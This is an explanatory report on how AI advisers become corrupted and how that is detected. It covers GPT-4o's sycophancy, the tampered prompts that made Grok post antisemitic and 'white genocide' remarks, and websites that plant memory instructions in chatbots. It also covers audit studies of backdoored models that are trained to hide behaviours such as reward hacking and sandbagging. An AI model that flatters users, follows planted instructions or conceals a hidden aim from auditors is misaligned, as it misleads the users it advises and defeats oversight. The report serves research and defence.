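In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that several changes, each of which had looked like an improvement, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. One of the changes was a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company hasn't shown how much each change contributed.

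OpenAI had good evidence from its testing but misread it. Automated tests looked fine, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version and liked it, while some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' impressions. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the metrics look good.

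The update also broke OpenAI's own rules. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that its published specification has a whole section on avoiding sycophancy. A company can therefore write a standard and still train a model that doesn't meet it.

Fortune also reports a rival explanation. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompt from before and after the withdrawal and found differences that could explain the flattery. But OpenAI had rewritten the prompt on the Sunday night as a fix, so the two versions would differ even if the training was entirely to blame.

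### Changes to Grok's instructions

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people publicly on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, it began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes someone who asked it to confirm a baseball player's salary and got an explanation of both the genocide claim and an anti-apartheid song.

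xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Users noticed the problem, and heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* puts its length at several hours. Someone then deleted many of the replies. xAI gave its explanation late the following day, having ignored reporters' questions for more than a day.

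xAI didn't say who had made the change, but its promise to stop employees from altering the prompt without a review suggests an insider. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the change bypassed the existing review process. IT-Online reports that xAI also promised a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock and began publishing its system prompts. This was the second such case in three months, as xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change when Grok briefly censored some sources in February. Grok also questioned the death toll of the Holocaust in May, and when The Decoder (2025) reported this, xAI had not said whether the same change was responsible.

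This is the closest real case to the experiments in which researchers steered chatbots with written instructions. One person with access changed the answers that everyone received, but did it clumsily. If the instruction had been to raise the subject only when someone asked about South Africa, the answers would have looked like ordinary opinions.

Late on 7 July 2025, xAI updated some of Grok's code, and for 16 hours the chatbot posted antisemitic remarks and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". xAI froze Grok's account on X the following evening, though people could still talk to it privately. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the company blamed outdated code, which it then removed. According to KEYT, the instructions at fault were not to worry about offending "politically correct" people and to reflect the tone and language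 of the post Grok was answering. The second instruction amounts to an order to be sycophantic, since a chatbot that mirrors its users will answer hateful posts with more hate.

Musk gave other explanations. On 9 July, he wrote that Grok had been too compliant with users. On 12 July, he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (quoted in Maginative, 2025). Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, made a similar point in Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Chatbots start from unfiltered internet text, and he thinks the changes to Grok made it more likely to reproduce the toxic part.

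These explanations are compatible, because the training text supplied the material and the instructions made Grok more likely to use it. But if Musk and Hall are right, deleting the instructions removed only the immediate cause. The OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026) reports that X was again investigating racist posts by Grok in March 2026, although nobody has shown that these posts had the same cause.

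The next version, Grok 4, had a fault more relevant to advice. Users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's views before answering. xAI explained that when someone asked Grok 4 what it thought, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could match the company's view. Willison (2025) quotes this explanation and xAI's fix, a new line in the system prompt telling Grok to form its answers independently. Erler and Müller worried about companies that program an adviser to suit themselves, but by xAI's account nobody had told Grok to promote Musk's opinions. Even so, a user who asked about a strike or an election could have got those opinions, presented as the chatbot's own analysis.

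A related fault in Grok 4 shows how retrieved text can bring back an earlier failure. When people asked for its surname, it searched the web, found jokes about the events of 7 and 8 July, and called itself "MechaHitler" again.

### Recommendations planted by outsiders

Many websites now have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's own chatbot with a request to summarise the page. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that some of these buttons add an instruction to remember the site as a trusted source, or to recommend the company first. The request and the instruction are written into the button's link, and the chatbot receives them as if the user had typed them.

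Suppose the office worker clicks such a button on an article about workplace disputes, published by a firm that runs complaint hotlines for employers, and her chatbot stores the instruction as a note. Three weeks later, she asks it whether to report her colleague. The chatbot may favour the firm's guidance, and she has no reason to connect the answer with an article she has forgotten.

Microsoft's security researchers looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different messages of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services. The most aggressive inserted whole paragraphs of marketing copy. All came from real businesses, not criminals, and one of the businesses sold security products. Free software for making such buttons is advertised as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

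The practice can do harm even though the businesses are legitimate. Microsoft points out that many of the sites have comment sections, and a chatbot that has come to treat a site as reliable may also treat strangers' comments there as reliable.

Microsoft's report counts attempts, whether or not they succeeded. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier in Copilot, its own assistant. The report's story of a finance director who commits millions to the wrong supplier after clicking a button is invented. Pulipaka and colleagues found that models often store planted notes in laboratory tests, but that doesn't establish how many of these 50 messages worked on anyone.

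The figure of 50 is also an uncertain measure of attempts. The researchers looked only at links sent by email, so they would have missed buttons that nobody emailed. Every message they found contained a phrase like "remember" or "trusted source", which are the words Microsoft advises security teams to search for. If its own researchers searched this way, they would have missed any company that worded its request differently.

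Microsoft has added filters to Copilot that look for known attacks and separate the user's instructions from outside material. Users of most assistants can also open the list of notes the assistant has stored and delete any they don't recognise. A planted note can last indefinitely if nobody deletes it, whereas OpenAI and xAI each ended their failures within days by changing one central system.

### Which failures come to light

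The table sorts the main cases by origin, relying on the companies' own explanations of the cause.

| Case | Origin | How long it lasted | How it came to light |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | accident in training | about five days | users' complaints and company monitoring |
| Grok and South Africa, May 2025 | apparently an insider | several hours | users saw irrelevant answers |
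| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | accident in an update | 16 hours | the posts were public |
| Grok 4 and Musk's opinions, July 2025 | accident | not stated | users noticed its searches |
| Planted recommendations, 2026 | outsiders | until the user deletes the note | a search of links in email |

The first three were easy to see. GPT-4o praised nearly everything, and Grok talked about South Africa to people who had asked about baseball. Their short durations don't show that companies usually catch failures quickly, because a table like this leaves out failures that nobody has noticed. The planted recommendations were much less visible, and specialists found them by looking for them.

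The same bias affects the most recent case. The OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Grok gave some users gibberish, mainly on a version called Grok Lite, until xAI fixed what it called a temporary bug. The gibberish was nearly harmless as advice, since nobody can follow a recommendation that makes no sense.

These cases show that such failures happen in products that millions of people use, but not how often. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many updates caused no trouble, how many employees could have changed a prompt but didn't, and how many changes remain undiscovered. For the planted recommendations, it would also require knowing how many people clicked, how many chatbots stored the note, and how many later answers the note altered.

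The explanations come from the companies at fault, which have reasons to prefer some causes to others. A company can blame one person by calling a change "unauthorised", or avoid blaming anyone by citing "outdated code". Outsiders can compare xAI's published prompts with Grok's behaviour, but they can't inspect the training changes that OpenAI blames for GPT-4o's flattery. OpenAI didn't report how many people took the flattering version's advice during those five days, or what they did as a result.

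## Tests of methods for detecting a corrupted or manipulated adviser

An adviser that left the regulator out of its answers would be much harder to spot than one that flattered everybody, so somebody would have to look for the fault. Researchers have tried labelling manipulative replies, warning users, screening answers for false claims and searching the model itself, but they have tested these methods mostly on faults they planted themselves.

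### Labels inside the conversation

In the experiments on steered chatbots, few users seemed to notice a hidden aim. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested whether labels beside a chatbot's replies would protect users. Each of 488 people in the United States chose an everyday question to ask and rated from 0 to 100 how true a related statement was. They then sent seven to ten messages to a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. For example, the chatbot might nudge someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions.

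The researchers randomly assigned 238 people to use DISARM, an interface that labels manipulation as it happens. After the chatbot's third reply, these participants saw a notice that it could be manipulative, followed by a short tutorial. A tag under each manipulative reply identified the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Participants could open the reply to see the manipulative phrase, the tactic (such as flattery) and the hidden aim it might serve. They could also open a summary of the whole conversation. The other 250 people used the same chatbot without labels.

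| Average after the conversation | Without labels | With labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Movement towards the harmful belief (points out of 100) | 15.3 | 3.3 |
| Trust in the chatbot's good intentions (1 to 7) | 5.02 | 3.51 |
| Chatbot is ethical (1 to 7) | 4.59 | 2.81 |
| Chatbot is capable (1 to 7) | 5.09 | 4.09 |
| Advice is biased (1 to 7) | 4.30 | 5.55 |
| Plans to act on some of the advice (1 to 7) | 4.24 | 3.23 |

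The labels reduced the average movement towards the harmful belief by 12 points, or 78%. After adjusting for topic, the uncertainty range is about 8 to 16 points, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance. People's confidence in their beliefs rose by about 11 points in both groups.

Before revealing the chatbot's aim, Smith and colleagues also asked participants what they thought it was, but they don't report the answers. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people could identify the aim. Correct answers from participants given labels would have been hard to interpret anyway, because the labels named possible aims.

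DISARM took its labels from the chatbot's own plans rather than from a detector. Before each reply, the chatbot wrote a plan that chose at most one tactic and one aim. A company that wanted to hide its chatbot's aim wouldn't supply such a plan. Smith and colleagues also tried labelling replies from the text of the conversations alone, but found this unreliable. Two of them labelled the same 100 replies and agreed only moderately (0.35 to 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). A language model's labels agreed with theirs barely more than chance would predict (0.01 to 0.11). The experiment therefore estimates how much a very well-informed detector would help users, but nobody has yet built one that works from the conversation alone.

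The 12-point reduction may also overstate how much the labels improved people's judgement. The chatbot had instructions to back off when a user resisted, so people with labels may have faced less pressure once they started to object. Some may have kept their second rating close to their first because the notice had told them the chatbot might be manipulating them.

A more serious gap is that every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so nobody saw labels on an honest one. The experiment therefore can't show whether people had learned to spot bad advice or had started to distrust everything the chatbot told them. Appropriate reliance requires people to keep following good advice. If they reject whatever is labelled, a detector that often labels honest replies could do more harm than good.

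The labels may also have affected trust in other chatbots. Before the experiment and again at the end, participants rated how far AI assistants in general have their users' best interests in mind. The average fell from 4.61 to 4.18 among participants who saw labels, but only from 4.60 to 4.54 among those who didn't, although everyone had learned about the manipulation by then. The larger drop in trust would be sensible if many AI advisers were manipulative, but harmful if few were.

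People with labels questioned the chatbot's motives in only 4.6% of their messages, argued with the content of its advice in 28.4%, and went along without resistance in 40.5%. People who went along in more of their messages tended to move further towards the harmful belief, with a correlation of 0.28. This doesn't establish that arguing protected anyone, because people who are hard to persuade may argue more.

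### General warnings

A general warning that an adviser may be biased is much easier to provide than labels, because it requires no detection. Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested such warnings in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, which describes two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote about subjects such as the death penalty while an AI assistant offered biased suggestions for completing their text. Their attitudes shifted towards the position the suggestions supported.

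Warnings made no difference, whether people received them before or after using the assistant. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American. Most participants described the suggestions as "reasonable and balanced", according to the neuroscience news site The Transmitter. People who are warned about bias but then see nothing biased may conclude that the warning doesn't apply to them.

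DISARM may have worked better because it pointed to particular phrases instead of leaving people to find the bias themselves. The task may matter too, since an argument someone has accepted into her own essay could be harder to disown than one a chatbot gave her. The two studies differ in too many ways to settle this. A direct test would give users of the same chatbot either a general warning or specific labels. Smith and colleagues can't make that comparison, because everyone in their labelled group received the notice, the tags, the explanations and the summary together.

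At the end of the experiment, the researchers told all participants that the chatbot had used manipulative tactics, and revealed its aim. Among people without labels, the average rating for planning to act on the advice then fell from 4.24 to 3.63. That was still higher than the 3.23 that people with labels had given before the reveal, so learning about the manipulation afterwards seems to have had less effect than learning about it during the conversation. But some of the advice may have been useful despite the hidden aim, so people who still planned to follow part of it weren't necessarily making a mistake.

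### Screening answers for false claims

Alber and colleagues' poisoned medical models passed standard benchmarks, but *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning* (2025) also tested a way to catch their harmful answers. The method compares a model's output with a knowledge graph, a database of concepts and the established relationships between them. If the model recommends a drug for a disease and the graph has no link between the two, a program can flag the answer for review.

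The method caught 91.9% of harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful content caught (*R*) with the share of flags that were correct (*P*), was 85.7%. The standard formula makes it possible to work out the second figure:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R), so P = F1 × R / (2R − F1) ≈ 0.80

About one flag in five was therefore a false alarm. The share of harmless answers the method would flag depends on how much of the test material was harmful. If, for example, half of it was, the method would have caught 919 of every 1,000 harmful items and wrongly flagged about 226 of every 1,000 harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 23%.

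That rate would be a problem in ordinary use, where most answers are harmless. If a hospital's chatbot gave 10,000 answers and 100 were harmful, the method would catch about 92 of the harmful ones but also flag over 2,200 harmless ones, so about 96% of its flags would be false. Doctors who had to check every flag might soon stop taking them seriously. The test material may have contained a different share of harmful content, which would change these numbers, but any detector of rare faults needs a very low false-alarm rate.

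A similar graph of employment law could catch a chatbot that gave the office worker a false deadline for reporting fraud. It would not cover whether she ought to speak to her colleague privately first. It would also miss true but one-sided answers, such as one that left out the regulator, and most of the steering that Sabour and colleagues tested. Someone must keep the graph accurate and up to date, and anyone who could alter it could make the screen approve false answers.

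### Searching a model for planted behaviour

Fendley and colleagues explain that a successful backdoor barely affects a model's ordinary test scores. Researchers therefore run audit games, in which one group plants a behaviour in a model and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 auditing game in which Marks and colleagues gave a model the aim of reward hacking and trained it to conceal this. Reward hacking means getting high scores from the system that grades the model's answers without doing what its builders intended. Three of the four teams found the hidden aim. In another 2025 game, by Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could only question the models could not identify the ones that deliberately did badly on tests.

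Games with human teams are hard to repeat, because the players know the answer afterwards. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 altered models and used another AI model as the investigator. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, using four training recipes for each behaviour. Several are behaviours that a corrupted adviser might have, such as deferring to users who are wrong, steering conversations towards emotional attachment, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained the models not to confess.

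The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It questioned each altered model at length and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. The researchers counted the audit as a success if another language model judged any of the guesses to be right. They ran 16 audits of each altered model with each set of tools. The table gives the success rates for ordinary chat and for some of the tools they added to it.

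| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| The model continues an answer that someone else has begun | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

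For the three most successful tools, a helper model wrote many different prompts and collected the results. Without the helper, these tools did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the investigator often didn't use them. In two-thirds of the audits that offered plain-text continuation, the investigator never used it.

Having the model write the user's messages was especially useful for detecting behaviour that depends on who is asking. Some of the altered models gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this in ordinary chat. When the model wrote users' messages, it invented users who said they worked for Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies, and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 audits of one such model and 14 of 16 audits of another.

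This is a promising way to search for a backdoor because the auditor doesn't have to guess the trigger. The training examples that taught the model when to change its behaviour may also have taught it to reproduce the cue. But working for a particular company is a recognisable condition, and none of the 14 behaviours depends on a fixed phrase. Success here therefore doesn't establish that the method would find the backdoors planted by Souly and colleagues, which did depend on one.

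Some tools misled the investigator. Petri's reports helped it find the models that deferred to users, raising its success from 17 to 41 of 64 audits. On models that withheld information to protect animals, the same reports reduced its success from 60 to 37 of 64, because it followed Petri's leads and neglected its own questions. Altering models to make them more honest often made them admit to faults they didn't have. A chatbot's admission that it has a hidden aim is therefore weak evidence, as is a denial.

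Tools that read a model's internal activity without altering it gave mixed results. One tool breaks the activity down into features that people can interpret. Ordinary chat exposed one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 audits. This tool raised that to 8 of 16 by drawing attention to features related to regulation and criticism of government. The researchers had used that model while refining their tools, so the tool may help less on a new model. Across all 56 models, it gave little benefit.

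### Planted faults and real ones

The success rates don't measure false alarms. Every model in the collection had a planted behaviour, and the investigator could make nine wrong guesses and still succeed. If it also made ten plausible guesses about an unaltered model, a regulator would have to check each one before using its findings. To measure false alarms, Sheshadri and colleagues would need to include unaltered models and let the investigator report that it found nothing.

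Success also depended heavily on the training recipe. Across all tools, the investigator found the behaviour in an average of 51.3% of audits for the easiest recipe and 22.2% for the hardest. On models trained with the hardest recipe, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which recipe, if any, resembles how a real adviser would acquire a hidden aim.

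Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that they used a narrow set of extra training examples, which can leave concentrated, readable traces inside a model. A fault that developed gradually over all of training might be more diffuse.

There are also reasons to expect real audits to go better. A model with an accidental fault, such as GPT-4o's flattery, hasn't been trained to hide it. The investigator in the experiments was a small model with a limited budget, and a stronger one might use the tools better. An auditor inside the company could also read the training data. The experiments don't show whether these reasons outweigh the reasons to expect real audits to go worse.

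### Matched questions

Anyone who can send a chatbot many questions can look for bias without access to its internal workings. In a behavioural comparison, the tester asks pairs of questions that differ only in whose interest is at stake and checks whether the answers systematically favour one side. This measures the advice itself, which is an advantage over quizzing the model about facts, because Tian and Rizoiu found that a model's direct answers were a poor guide to its effect on decisions.

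In a hypothetical test, an auditor suspects that the office worker's chatbot protects her employer. He writes 200 descriptions of misconduct at work and submits each one twice, once with the employer's name and once with the name of a similar firm that has no connection to the chatbot. He then counts the answers that mention an outside regulator.

| | Mentioned for the other firm | Not mentioned for the other firm |
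| --- | --- | --- |
| Mentioned for the employer | 110 | 8 |
| Not mentioned for the employer | 32 | 50 |

The chatbot mentions a regulator in 59% of its answers about the employer and 71% of those about the other firm. In 160 of the pairs it treats the two firms alike, so only the remaining 40 can show a bias. In 32 of these it mentions a regulator only for the other firm, and in 8 only for the employer. If the name made no difference, each of the 40 would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would happen about once in 5,500 tests.

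Each answer may look innocent by itself. The chatbot also leaves out the regulator in 58 answers about the other firm, perhaps often for good reason. The office worker sees only one answer, so she couldn't detect the bias from her own conversation.

But a tilt doesn't prove a hidden aim, because the employer may have an unusually good complaints procedure that the model learned about from public documents. The auditor could check this by giving the model the same description of each firm's procedure, and by comparing pairs of firms that have no stake in the chatbot. He should also ask the same questions twice to measure how much the answers vary by chance.

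Tian and Rizoiu used a control of this kind. They subtracted the amount by which two models trained on true statements disagreed with each other before attributing any difference to false statements. In a related test, some models trained only on true statements answered every direct question correctly but failed most of the decisions they were asked to write out. Without models trained on true statements for comparison, the researchers could have attributed damage from the extra training to false statements.

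Detecting a smaller tilt takes many more questions. If the gap were 3 percentage points instead of 12, with the two firms still treated differently in a fifth of pairs, the auditor would need about 1,700 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance threshold. A program can ask that many questions cheaply. But if he tested 50 possible beneficiaries at the same threshold, he should expect two or three to look favoured by chance, so he would need to retest any positive result with new questions.

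Comparisons of this kind have exposed faults in ordinary models, including the bias towards answering "no" that Cheung, Maier and Lieder found. The investigator in *AuditBench* also used a comparison to confirm the favouritism towards Anthropic staff. Researchers have less evidence on how often the method would find a hidden aim when the auditor does not know whom it serves. The auditor has to choose which interests to compare and which feature of the answers to count. For example, an auditor who counts mentions of the regulator will miss a chatbot that mentions it every time but makes reporting sound frightening.

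### Rare triggers

A backdoor makes sampling much less effective. Suppose its trigger occurs in one in 10,000 ordinary questions. An auditor who tries 1,000 ordinary questions has about a 10% chance of including the trigger, and would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance. The auditor would then have to recognise that one odd answer among thousands was more than a mistake.

A tester who finds no corrupted answers can conclude only that they are probably rare. If 1,000 randomly chosen questions produce none, he can be 95% confident that the fault affects less than about 0.3% of such questions. If a chatbot received 40 million requests for personal advice a week, 0.3% would still be 120,000 corrupted answers. The 0.3% limit also doesn't apply to real use if the test questions are unlike those that real users ask.

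Auditors can improve their chances of finding a backdoor by searching the training data for unusual repeated material, or by getting the model to reproduce what it learned, as Sheshadri and colleagues did. Checking a sample of real conversations would also help, because a backdoor that harms many users must have a trigger that appears in their questions. However, usually only companies have access to these private records.

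### Checks on the builder

Some of the most useful evidence about an adviser is in its builder's files. A published system prompt could reveal an instruction to promote a product or to keep complaints from reaching a regulator, but not an aim that the builder trained into the model. Readers also have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use. Publishing Grok's prompts didn't prevent its antisemitic posts in July 2025. If an employer runs its own version of a chatbot, the developer's published prompt won't include any instructions the employer added.

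Researchers haven't settled whether publishing system prompts helps users, and the model by Li and Madarász gives a theoretical reason to doubt it. None of the experiments on steered chatbots compared the decisions of people who were given the system prompt with those of people who weren't. Few users would read a long prompt, so publication would probably help them mainly through journalists and researchers who did.

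A record of changes would list every change to the prompt, the model and the training data, with the time and the person responsible. It could have shown who altered Grok's instructions on 14 May 2025, which xAI never disclosed. It would also help after an audit, when the builder can still change the adviser. An auditor who keeps a digital fingerprint of the files he examined can later check whether the files in use are the same.

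An insider who can bypass a review, as happened with Grok's prompt, might also bypass a change record unless someone outside the company held a copy. The record also can't show that an approved change was harmless, since OpenAI knew exactly what it had changed in GPT-4o and still released the update. Software engineers have long used change records, but the experiments on corrupted advisers haven't tested whether these records lead to earlier detection.

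Outside auditors could apply all the methods described so far, and the audit games come closest to testing their work. The results suggest that auditors' success depends heavily on their access to the model. The three most successful tools in *AuditBench* let the investigator do things that public chat windows normally don't allow, such as writing the start of the model's answer. An auditor limited to ordinary chat would have been closer to the 35.5% success rate than to the 58.0%. The games don't test the auditor's independence, which may be doubtful if the model's builder chooses and pays the auditor.

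Embedded evaluators would be outsiders who work inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for them in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026, and Anthropic committed to accepting them. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to do the same. Evaluators with enough access could watch a change being made, read the reasons for it and compare the adviser's answers before and after. They might have sided with the expert testers who thought the GPT-4o update felt slightly off.

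The pledges are too recent for anyone to know how well the arrangement works. Much will depend on whether the evaluators can see the training data, publish their findings without the company's permission and delay a release. Amodei proposed the evaluators as part of a plan to control the pace of AI development, so they may concentrate on dangerous capabilities and might never count how often a chatbot mentions the regulator.
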